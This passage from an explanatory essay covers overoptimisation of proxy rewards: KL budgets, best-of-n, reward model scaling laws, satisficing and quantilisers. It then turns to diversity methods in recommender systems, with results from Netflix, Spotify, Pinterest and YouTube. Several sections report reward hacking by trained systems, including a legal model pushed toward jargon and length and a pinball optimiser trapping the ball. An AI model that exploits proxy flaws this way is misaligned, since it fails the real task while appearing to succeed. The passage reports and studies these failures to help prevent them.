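with natural logarithms. Suppose a model answers complaints with an apology half the time and an explanation the other half. Training that raises the share of apologies to 90% produces a KL of 0.37, and training that makes an apology certain produces 0.69. Making a one-in-a-thousand answer certain produces 6.9.

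A developer can also optimise without any training. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This has a KL of

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The formula comes from the answers' ranks. An answer that beats a fraction *u* of the original model's answers becomes *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1) times as likely, because it has to beat the other *n* − 1 answers to be chosen. The KL is the average logarithm of that ratio over the winning answers. For *n* = 16, it is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 and best-of-60,000 has a KL of 10, so each extra unit of KL soon requires almost three times as many answers.

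### Where the true score peaks

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Human judgements would have cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised against these smaller proxies and used the large model to check the results.

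For best-of-*n*, they found that the gain in the true score follows

*d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √KL.

Here α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks with a gain of 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. The researchers chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

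Bell-shaped noise in the proxy would make the true score rise more slowly but could not make it fall, so the researchers attribute the drop after the peak mainly to extremal Goodhart.

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, *d*(α − β log *d*), and needs much more KL for a similar result. A KL limit that suits best-of-*n* may therefore be far too low for reinforcement learning. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons generally improved the true score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL at which the true score peaked.

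A team can also replace the proxy during optimisation. Suppose it divides the same distance *d* into *k* rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same in every round, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, or about 1.4β*d* for four rounds. The researchers derived this but did not test it.

### How much optimisation the data can support

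The 2022 study found no clean formula for how these curves depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons the reward model has learned from and *K* is the KL budget.

Their theory imagines a huge list of possible answers whose true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability *p* of being relevant to a given prompt. They prove that

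gain ≤ σ √(2 min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))).

The part that depends on data comes from counting answers. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, and about 2*pM* of those are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so picking one gains nothing on average, and the system can do no better than the best of about 2*pM* answers. The best of *N* draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is, on average, at most σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean. This limit grows very slowly with *N*. With σ = 1, it is 3.0 for 100 answers and 4.3 for 10,000.

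The part that depends on *K* holds however much data there is. A policy that ignores the true scores gains nothing on average, and moving probability towards better answers increases the KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues show that the gain is at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for every positive *t*. This bound is lowest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

The two limits meet when *K* is about log(*pM*), so Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget near that value. A smaller budget leaves some of what the data could support unused. A larger one can't raise that limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

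The probability *p* describes how well comparisons made for one prompt apply to others. A help desk for a single product probably has a higher *p* than a general assistant. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, *p* is 1, and the suggested *K* for 300,000 comparisons is about 12.6. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant, the suggested *K* for the same number of comparisons is about 8.

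More data raises the ceiling slowly. With *p* = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log(*pM*) from 6.9 to 13.8, so the ceiling rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. With *p* = 0.01, the same increase raises log(*pM*) from 2.3 to 9.2, so the ceiling doubles.

The budget rule is a rough guide. *p*, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylised measure, cannot be read directly from a dataset. Their proof that a system can reach the ceiling replaces *M* with √(2*M*) inside the logarithm, so with a million comparisons and *p* = 1, extra KL might stop helping anywhere between about 7 and 14. Exceeding the budget does no harm in their model if the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, but real reward models fall short of that, so exceeding it can do harm in practice.

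To test how the gain depends on *M*, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, then found the number of candidates at which best-of-*n* selection gave the highest true score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*.

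These results rule out fast growth with data but are less decisive about the exact curve. For the smallest proxy, log *M* explained 99.0% of the variation, too close to the figure for √log *M* to tell the two apart. For the two larger proxies, √log *M* fitted better. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the comparisons.

The experiment doesn't test the advice about *K*, because choosing the best of 8,192 answers gives a KL of only 8, and the rule suggests 12.6 for the largest dataset if *p* is 1. The researchers also got more comparisons by adding prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the wider range of prompts.

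### A training run with its limits in the wrong place

A system can have several limits and still fail. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately designed the proxy to reward citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. During training, the proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

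After training, only 11% of the model's replies included the required line with "Yes" or "No", down from 90% before. Of the 35 or so replies that still had one, 66% were right, compared with 56% before training, but this sample is too small to show that training left the model's legal reasoning intact.

This run had a KL penalty, a cap on the reward for length, and a maximum of 256 tokens per reply. The length reward kept growing up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold, so the model filled all the available space. Because the instructions put the answer at the end, the token limit probably cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say how much of the fall came from the cutoff and how much from a learned reluctance to answer. They suggest asking for the answer first and capping the length reward at a length below the token limit. They ran the experiment once, on one model.

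Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333, but the logged KL stayed below 0.01 and so gave little warning. A given KL can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(KL/2), which here allows a fall of about 8 percentage points. If the log had recorded the divergence of whole replies, the larger fall would have been impossible except by chance. The log may instead have recorded an average per token, which would need multiplying by the length of the reply. A team that copies a KL budget from another project should check whether it is per token or per reply.

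### Penalties, early stopping and several reward models

Developers usually put a price on divergence instead of fixing a budget. In the standard method that Wang and colleagues describe, training maximises

average reward − λ × KL.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, rising to 99.3% with λ = 0.2. A large enough error in the reward model can therefore still dominate the policy's choice, because a high enough score outweighs the penalty.

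Early stopping is a simpler way to limit optimisation. The team saves the model at intervals, asks people to compare the saved versions, and keeps the one they like best. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At the same KL divergence, the penalty raised proxy scores but not true scores. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

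Another approach is to score answers with an ensemble of reward models and distrust answers whose scores vary widely. Suppose three reward models score one answer 7, 7 and 6, and another 10, 9 and 2. The second has the higher average, but the max–min rule picks the first because its lowest score is higher. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If all three learned from the same comparisons that long answers are better, they will all give a long, bad answer a high score. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation, including a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that ensembles do not eliminate it.

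### Accepting an option that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that meets a threshold instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing system might accept any feed with a proxy score of at least 10. The balanced feed at (5, 5, 5, 5) meets that threshold, but so does the feed at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which has no diversity or well-being. The threshold removes the pressure to choose the extreme feed but still allows it.

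A satisficing agent can still maximise the probability that it has met its target. If told to make 100 paperclips, it might count them again and again or build walls around them. *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, a research plan for agents that don't maximise anything, tries to prevent this by setting the required probability of success well below 100%. Its agents aim for an average return within a chosen range, so they have no reason to go further once they reach it. As with the delivery van, though, limiting the average doesn't rule out extreme results on any one occasion.

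Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different remedy, the *quantiliser*. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people would normally take and how often. It ranks those actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative frequencies. With *q* = 0.1, it chooses from the best-scoring tenth. With *q* = 1, it imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to things people sometimes do.

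A quantiliser never makes any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If every action does some hidden amount of harm, zero or more, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from imitating people. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system that must make money on the stock market and isn't penalised for causing a crash. Suppose one human trading plan in a million would cause a crash. A maximiser will choose that plan every time if it has the highest expected profit, but a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 will choose it at most once in 100,000 decisions on average.

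Limits that look similar can differ enormously on a case like this one.

| Limit | Highest possible chance of choosing the one-in-a-million plan |
|---|---|
| None | Certain |
| Satisficing, if the plan meets the threshold | Certain |
| KL budget of 1.84 | About 17% |
| Best-of-16, which has a KL of 1.84 | 16 in a million |
| Quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 | 10 in a million |

The third and fourth rows have the same KL. A KL budget limits an average over all answers, so a policy can use nearly all of it to make one rare plan much more likely. Best-of-16 can't do this, because the proxy can only select from 16 ordinary samples, and the plan has to be among them. Capping how much more likely each action can become protects against rare disasters much better than a KL budget does.

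### When the quantiliser's guarantee fails

The quantiliser's guarantee assumes that hidden effects are costs, or benefits with a known limit. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. Some ordinary actions may have large unmeasured benefits that offset the harm done by others, and ranking actions by the proxy could discard the beneficial ones. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

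Even where the guarantee holds, quantilising is worthwhile only if the proxy gain exceeds the extra risk. Suppose imitating people causes hidden harm of 1 on average. Moving to *q* = 0.1 raises the worst-case average to 10, so the proxy value has to rise by more than 9 to improve the guarantee. According to *when to use quantilization*, quantilising works best when a group of actions that people take fairly often scores much higher than the rest.

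Carey compared quantilisers with imitation and full optimisation in three simulated tasks, each with a faulty proxy. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the optimiser made the robot lean until it fell. Another rewarded a car for being far to the right, so the car stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish line. In a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

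Quantilisers beat the optimisers on the true objective in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The quantilisers had to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts, and a small *q* leaves very few of those. For example, the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

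Taylor recognised that repeated decisions cause a further problem. If a system quantilises each of ten decisions separately with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. This gives much less protection against a harmful plan of ten unusual steps than against a single harmful action. Quantilising whole plans restores the limit to a factor of 10, but requires a base distribution over those plans.

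### Keeping quantities within a range

Living things usually need enough of something, such as food or body heat, but not too much. *Homeostasis* is the process of keeping such quantities within a healthy range. A designer can copy it by penalising a system for going above a target as well as for falling below it. Excess then lowers the score, so a system that maximises the score has no reason to produce too much.

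In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can follow such a target. At each of 100 steps, a model chose how much to add to a quantity that also changed at random. The model earned a point for each unit it added. If the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, ten times each.

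Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often did well for a while and then pushed one far past its target. By the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was adding more than 300 units at a time to a quantity almost 11,000 above its target. At each step, it earned about 300 points for the units it added and lost about 110,000.

The models scored very badly on the measure they could see, so they weren't exploiting a flaw in it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying the pattern of their own recent actions, among other possible explanations. They present selected runs and don't report how often each failure occurred, and newer models may do better. The results are a reason not to rely on a written instruction to stay within a range. If exceeding the range would be serious, ordinary software can block any action that would increase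 the quantity once it is above its target.

In another test, the models allocated ten units at each step between two goals with diminishing returns. Both models tended to put all the units into one goal, even though the score penalised imbalance. A hint in the instructions that balance was necessary helped but did not prevent the failure.

### What a limit costs

A limit on optimisation can block real improvements as well as harm. The quantiliser's bound applies equally to good outcomes. If people find a cure in one attempt in a million, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 that chooses among similar attempts will find it at most once in 10,000. Getting a system to do what people almost never manage therefore requires a very small *q*, which weakens the protection against harmful outcomes.

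For more ordinary improvements, limiting optimisation can sacrifice little because the true score is fairly flat near its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 25 answers achieves 84% of the gain from choosing the best of 1,400. If the team has underestimated β and it is actually 0.4, the best of 25 still gains 0.6, while the best of 1,400 gains nothing. A team unsure how good its proxy is can therefore give up a little of the gain for a large margin of safety, and avoid most of the computation.

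A more basic objection is that limits don't address the real problem, which is a capable agent with the wrong goals. A reader commenting on *My lab's small AI safety agenda* argued that a world made up of 10% paperclips and 90% other things nobody wants is no better than one full of paperclips. The reply was that people might survive in a world that is 10% paperclips, and that dropping maximisation is necessary for safety but not sufficient. This is a fair answer if the agent leaves the other 90% alone, but a limit on paperclips doesn't ensure that.

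An agent that doesn't maximise might also build one that does, since a maximiser is a very effective way to meet a threshold. MIRI replies that a quantiliser would rarely do this if people rarely do, but how rarely depends on the base distribution. If people would hand one task in a thousand to a powerful maximiser, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could do so for as many as one in ten. The designer can lower that figure by removing such actions from the base distribution before the system ranks the rest.

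Full optimisation can make sense for a narrow task, such as finding the cheapest flight from London to New York. Once a traveller has fixed the date and ruled out long stopovers, price covers nearly everything else that matters, and settling for a flight that is merely cheap enough loses them money. The traveller can also check the flight before paying. An assistant that books without asking has more ways to go wrong, so the designer might have it show the three cheapest flights and let the traveller choose.

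## Keeping variety in what a recommender shows

Limiting how hard a recommender optimises doesn't necessarily make its lists more varied. For example, a viewer might watch romances 70% of the time, and the system might score every romance above every action film. If half the catalogue is romance, a quantiliser that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth will still fill all ten slots with romances. To get variety, a designer has to change how the system scores a list or reserve slots for items that score badly.

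### How popular items stay popular

A recommender learns mainly from how people respond to the items it shows them. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which people can respond only to items they see, and the system trains on those responses and then shows more of the same items.

Suppose two new videos are equally good, and 60% of the people who watch either one like it. By chance, video A starts the day with 10 likes and video B with 9. If the site ranks videos by likes, and 900 of its 1,000 daily viewers watch the top video while the other 100 watch B, A ends the day with 550 likes and B with 69, so A's lead grows from 1 like to 481.

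Ranking by the share of viewers who liked a video would fix this case, but well-known videos would still have an advantage. A share based on a handful of views is unreliable, so a sensible system pulls it towards the average. Suppose 10% of viewers like a typical video, and the system adds 20 imaginary typical viewers to every record. If 3 of a new video's first 5 viewers liked it, its estimate is 5 out of 25, or 20%. An established video that 3,000 of 10,000 viewers liked has an estimate of 30%, so the system shows that one. The new video stays at five views, so its estimate never becomes more accurate. Researchers call this tendency to favour well-known items *popularity bias*, and here it comes from reasonable caution about small samples.

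### Variety for one person and variety across everyone

A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making different people's choices more alike. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four users and four pieces of content. At first each user plays a different piece, but then the recommender gets all four users to play both A and B. The last row below adds a case in which variety is high both within each user's choices and between users.

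| What the four users play | Entropy for each user | Entropy of all plays |
|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; D | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| A and B; A and B; A and B; A and B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A and B; C and D; A and B; C and D | 1 bit | 2 bits |

A recommender can show too little variety to each listener, which bores them, or too little across all listeners, which leaves new musicians unheard. No single listener would notice the second problem. A team should decide which kind of variety it wants to protect before choosing a method.

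### Better recommendations at Netflix

In a large experiment at Netflix, improving the recommender made viewing less concentrated on hits, the opposite of what popularity bias suggests. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other received every improvement Netflix released during the period, such as changes to the ranking model and to the weight it gave different user actions. None of these changes targeted titles by popularity.

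The researchers divided titles by how often people played them. The top 5% were "superstars", the bottom half were the "long tail", and the rest were the "middle tail". The improved system recommended fewer superstars and more middle-tail titles, and people's viewing shifted the same way. The change barely affected long-tail titles.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share of recommendations or plays. Two titles with half the plays each have an HHI of 0.5, and ten with a tenth each have an HHI of 0.1. The index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The drop for plays is equivalent to increasing the number of equally popular titles by about 1.2%.

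| Measure | Change with the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Positive ratings | +0.57% |

These changes are small. For someone who watches two hours a day, 0.37% is about 27 seconds. But the changes came from two months of routine work on a system Netflix had been improving for two decades.

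Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which a recommender shows a popular title when it can't identify a user's favourite. Suppose a superstar is the favourite of 60% of users, a middling title of 30% and a niche title of 10%. If the system identifies half of the middling title's fans and a tenth of the niche title's, it recommends the superstar to 84% of users. If an improvement raises those rates to 60% and 15%, the middling title's share of recommendations rises by 3 percentage points, the niche title's rises by half a point, and the superstar's falls by 3.5 points. Middling titles gain most because the system already finds superstars' fans, while niche titles have few fans and little data.

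The evidence that middling titles gain most comes from the experiment, since the main version of the model assumes this result. Aridor and colleagues expect the same pattern only where a recommender is already good at matching people with hits. A new service with little data might see a different pattern.

The average play did not clearly improve. The share of plays that lasted at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that earned a positive rating. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people were trying titles they would otherwise have skipped, which may have been weaker matches. They couldn't tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

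Random assignment makes the comparison credible, but all the researchers worked at Netflix during the project, and the company has an interest in finding that its improvements help both viewers and smaller productions. The experiment compared a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it doesn't show whether viewing on Netflix is more or less concentrated than it would be without a recommender. It does show that popularity bias comes partly from weak prediction, and that a team can reduce it by improving the model without adding a reward for variety.

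### Personalised podcasts at Spotify

The Netflix study measured variety across viewers but did not report whether each person's viewing covered more genres. Holtz and colleagues measured both kinds of variety in an experiment at Spotify, where several of them worked. The experiment ran for two weeks in spring 2019 and covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. Each user saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, a model chose the podcasts using each user's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

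Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. On average, people heard a narrower range of categories, with entropy 11.5% lower among those who streamed at least one podcast. But listeners differed more from one another, by 6.0% when the researchers compared each person's mix of categories with the average mix.

The second result isn't surprising, because the comparison group's lists were identical for everyone in the same demographic group. The first is harder to interpret, because personalisation led many more people to try podcasts, so the listeners in the two groups differed. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with or without personalisation, and found a similar fall of 11.3%.

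If the average had included people who played nothing, personalisation would have *increased* average variety per person by 21%. Someone who plays no podcasts has an entropy of zero, so turning non-listeners into listeners raises the average even if every listener's range gets narrower. A team that measures variety should check whether its average includes people who chose nothing.

The effects shrank quickly or disappeared after the experiment, so two weeks of narrower suggestions did not lock people into narrower listening. But the experiment was a weak test of feedback loops, because Spotify did not update the recommendations while it ran, and the shelf disappeared as soon as a user had streamed or followed a podcast.

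Other studies disagree about whether recommenders reduce variety. Holtz and colleagues cite one experiment that also found less variety for each person, and another in which a recommender left individual variety unchanged or higher but reduced variety across users. The studies used different algorithms, settings and measures. The second of those experiments counted the different products people bought, while Spotify's counted categories. Someone who listens to many more podcasts, all about true crime, has more variety by product but not by category.

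### When accurate recommendations bore people

A recommender could also correctly predict what people want today and still leave them worse off in a few years. The economist Samsun Knight (2026) explores this possibility in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, using a mathematical model in which people enjoy a style more as they get used to it and then less as they tire of it.

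Suppose a familiar style gives a listener 6 points of enjoyment at each hearing. An unfamiliar one gives 2 points at first and one more with each hearing, up to 9. After four hearings, the unfamiliar style has given 10 fewer points in total, and its total doesn't pull ahead until the tenth. A shorter trial would favour the familiar style, even though the listener would have preferred the new one for years afterwards. Knight suggests that early hip-hop might have failed such a trial in 1978.

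This short planning horizon does harm even if the system understands how tastes change. In Knight's other mechanism, the system gets causes wrong. It treats low engagement as a sign of low quality when the listener has not heard enough of the style. It also plays a good song until the listener is sick of it, then lowers its estimate of the song. Its predictions keep coming true because it keeps creating the conditions for them. Dolan (2026) explains in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that such a system eventually stops trying anything new.

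Knight finds that a moderately inaccurate recommender can serve listeners better than a more accurate one, because its errors expose them to new styles and make it play old favourites less often. If it is too inaccurate, it plays too many things that people will never like.

The model has not been tested on real listeners. Knight checked its results with 1,000 simulated trials, and they depend on how the model assumes enjoyment rises and falls. In the Netflix experiment, better recommendations increased viewing, and the effects held steady or grew over 60 days, but 60 days is too short to test claims about tastes that take years to form. Even if Knight is right, a designer needn't make a model less accurate. Deliberate exploration can provide the same exposure, and the designer can choose where to use it and measure how much it worsens the recommendations.

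There is better evidence that people get bored over shorter periods. At Pinterest, a site where people save images called Pins, engineers removed the part of the system that makes feeds diverse. People saved more Pins on the first day, but by the second week the effect had turned negative (He, He and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home feed*). The engineers add that people's responses to a repetitive feed then train the system to make the feed even more repetitive. Zvi and Kaminka (2026), in *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, likewise warn that repeating successful suggestions quickly bores users. They study systems in which a session ends as soon as someone rejects a suggestion.

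### Subtracting points for similarity

The simplest way to diversify a list is to penalise items that resemble those already on it. *Maximal marginal relevance* fills one slot at a time with the item that has the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and item A is already on the list. Item B has a relevance of 0.88 but is almost a copy of A, with a similarity of 0.95. Item C has a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.10.

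| Item | Relevance part | Similarity penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.7 × 0.88 = 0.616 | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.331 |
| C | 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.490 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 | 0.460 |

The system shows C. It would show B only if λ were above about 0.83. The right λ depends on how much users like variety and on how widely the relevance and similarity scores vary. If relevance varies by only a few hundredths between candidates and similarity runs from 0 to 1, similarity will determine nearly every slot even with λ at 0.7.

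Since early 2025 Pinterest has used a more elaborate method of this kind, *sliding spectrum decomposition*. It identifies the main topics or styles in a stretch of the feed and subtracts points from items whose topics have already had a lot of space there. The formula can also include other penalties, such as one that spreads out lower-quality or sensitive content without banning it. A Pin in a group of such content loses points for each nearby earlier Pin from the same group, and it loses more when the earlier Pin is closer. If there is one such Pin immediately before it and another three places back, the penalty is 1 + 1/3, multiplied by a weight that the designers choose.

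### Matching a person's own mix

Penalising similarity treats everyone alike, although some people want more variety than others. Calibration matches the mix of recommendations to each person's history, so someone whose viewing is 70% romance and 30% action gets seven romances and three action films in a list of ten.

*Calibrated Recommendations* explains that designers usually do this by reordering the output of an existing recommender. They take its top candidates, most often 100, and look for a list with a high value of

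(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × distance from the person's usual mix.

The distance is often the KL divergence between the two mixes. For this viewer, a list with one action film has a divergence of 0.154, a list with two has 0.028, and a list with three has zero. The second action film reduces the divergence much more than the third, so the system may stop at two if the third would displace a very good romance. A film with four genres usually counts as a quarter of a film in each.

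Calibration can't add variety that a person's history lacks. Someone who has watched only romances gets a list of only romances, which may be less varied than the uncalibrated list. The history may also reflect preferences the person no longer has, and it partly depends on what the recommender showed them. If it showed a viewer few action films last year, the viewer probably watched few, and calibration will preserve that proportion.

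A designer can calibrate to other features too, such as popularity. If half the films someone watches are obscure, about half the films on the list should be too. This can increase variety across viewers, because people who like obscure films stop getting the same hits as everyone else. The designer has to decide how little-watched a film must be to count as obscure.

The order of the list also matters. If all three action films are in the last three places, a viewer who looks only at the first five films sees only romance, even though the full list is calibrated.

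### Scoring a whole set at once

Maximal marginal relevance looks only at the single most similar item on the list. A *determinantal point process* (DPP) scores the set as a whole. It gives each possible set of items a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix that holds the items' relevance and similarity. For two items with relevance *r*₁ and *r*₂ and similarity *s*, a common version of the determinant is

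*r*₁² × *r*₂² × (1 − *s*²).

If item A has a relevance of 0.9, the pair A and B scores 0.061 and the pair A and C scores 0.393, so the process ranks the pair with C much higher. Two identical items score zero however relevant they are. We can picture each item as an arrow whose length is its relevance, and similar items point in similar directions. The determinant is the square of the area or volume that the arrows span, which is large when they are long and point in different directions.

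The two methods score an item differently when it overlaps with several others. Suppose a list already has a comedy and a western with nothing in common, and the next candidate is a comic western with a similarity of 0.6 to each. Maximal marginal relevance subtracts the same amount from the candidate's score as it would if the candidate resembled only the comedy. A DPP would multiply the score by 0.64 if the candidate resembled only one of the films, but multiplies it by 0.28 when it resembles both, because the list already covers most of what the comic western offers.

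Finding the best set is impractical for a large catalogue, so recommenders usually build a set greedily. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (2017) made this fast enough for live use. Choosing *N* items from *M* candidates takes a number of steps proportional to *N*²*M*. If items in a long feed need to differ only from their *w* nearest neighbours, the number of steps is proportional to *wNM*, which is a tenth as many for 100 items and a window of 10. The logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, but adding an item can lower it, so the usual guarantee that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best score doesn't automatically apply.

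YouTube has used DPPs to reorder its recommendations. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, report that this substantially increased both short-term and long-term engagement. Pinterest introduced a DPP in 2021, and when its engineers later removed it as a test, time spent fell by more than 2% after the first week. Pinterest has since replaced the DPP, mainly because its current method is faster and simpler to run.

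These results suggest that a platform can diversify a feed without losing engagement. The companies' own engineers reported both results, and they measured engagement, not user satisfaction.

All three methods are usually greedy algorithms, like the recommender that filled ten slots with romances. The only difference is that the score now depends on what is already on the list.

### Reserving slots for new items

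Reordering a list can't help a video that never gets onto the list of candidates. It also does little for variety across users if each user's list, however diverse, contains the same ten well-known items. Platforms therefore explore, and a simple way is to reserve slots for items they have little data about.

Su and colleagues at Google tested this on a short-video platform with billions of users. One group of users saw the ordinary feed. Another group saw a feed that reserved slots for videos that were new or had received few positive responses. The system still tried to match these videos to each user's interests.

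An ordinary A/B test would have missed the main benefit. If exploration helps people discover a good new video, the ordinary system soon recommends it to the comparison group too. The researchers therefore split both the users and the videos, and each group saw only its own share of the videos. They kept the proportions equal, for example 5% of users with 5% of videos. If 5% of users had explored the whole catalogue, each new video would have received only a twentieth of the exploratory views it would get after a full launch.

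They also stopped giving a video extra help once it had received a set number of positive responses, and counted only what happened afterwards, when the video had to succeed without that help.

| Positive responses after the extra help ended | Period | Change in number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
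| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration therefore found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. The gap between the groups widened over time. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the exploration group making more videos that people went on to discover.

The researchers also tested whether users benefit from a larger choice by hiding a random part of the catalogue from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and kept falling over time. The drop was larger when more videos were hidden. The researchers measured satisfaction with a model that predicts survey answers, so it is a proxy.

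Su and colleagues conclude that exploration improves users' long-term experience by enlarging the catalogue. The two experiments make this plausible but don't measure it directly, because losing videos at random may hurt users more than gaining newly discovered ones helps them. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off once the catalogue is large enough.

They also tested a version without reserved slots. As in Thompson sampling, the system draws each video's score at random from a range that is wider when it has less data about the video, then ranks the videos greedily by those scores. Over six weeks, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. These results are more direct evidence that exploration can help users, though the effects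 are small.

### What variety costs

Variety often reduces engagement at first. Su and colleagues note that showing less certain content commonly has this effect, and Pinterest's first-day result fits this. The loss may also last. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which a book app recommended genres that readers didn't normally choose. Readers chose a wider range of books but spent less time in the app. They may have been less interested or found a book sooner, but we can't tell which from the time they spent.

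Showing more items to avoid the trade-off can reduce purchases. The same survey describes an experiment that varied the number of products recommended to 1.6 million Alibaba customers. Customers who were shown more products were less likely to buy, mainly because too much choice led them to search less.

People may also dislike the variety they get. In interviews for *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), many users complained that recommenders kept suggesting familiar things. One said that personalisation "traps me in a boring circle". But some users whose lists covered several categories called them "messy", because items they had never looked at appeared in no clear order and for no clear reason. Presentation may therefore be part of the problem. A labelled row of unfamiliar genres could be easier to accept than the same films scattered through a list.

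People may accept a more varied list without changing what they choose. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of records from a mobile news app. Someone who clicks on five articles can't cover as many categories as a list of a hundred, so to avoid exaggerating the difference, Park compared each person's clicks with repeated random samples of the same number of recommended articles. Among 251 users with enough data, clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations, by 0.082 on the HHI. For example, if the recommendations were spread evenly over five categories, a difference of that size would be like reading evenly from about three and a half.

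The audit can't show why, because many clicks came from headlines, notifications and other parts of the app, and the records don't show which recommendations people saw. But a team that measures only the variety of its lists could report success when reading habits haven't changed. It should also measure the variety of what people choose, comparing equal numbers of recommended and chosen items.

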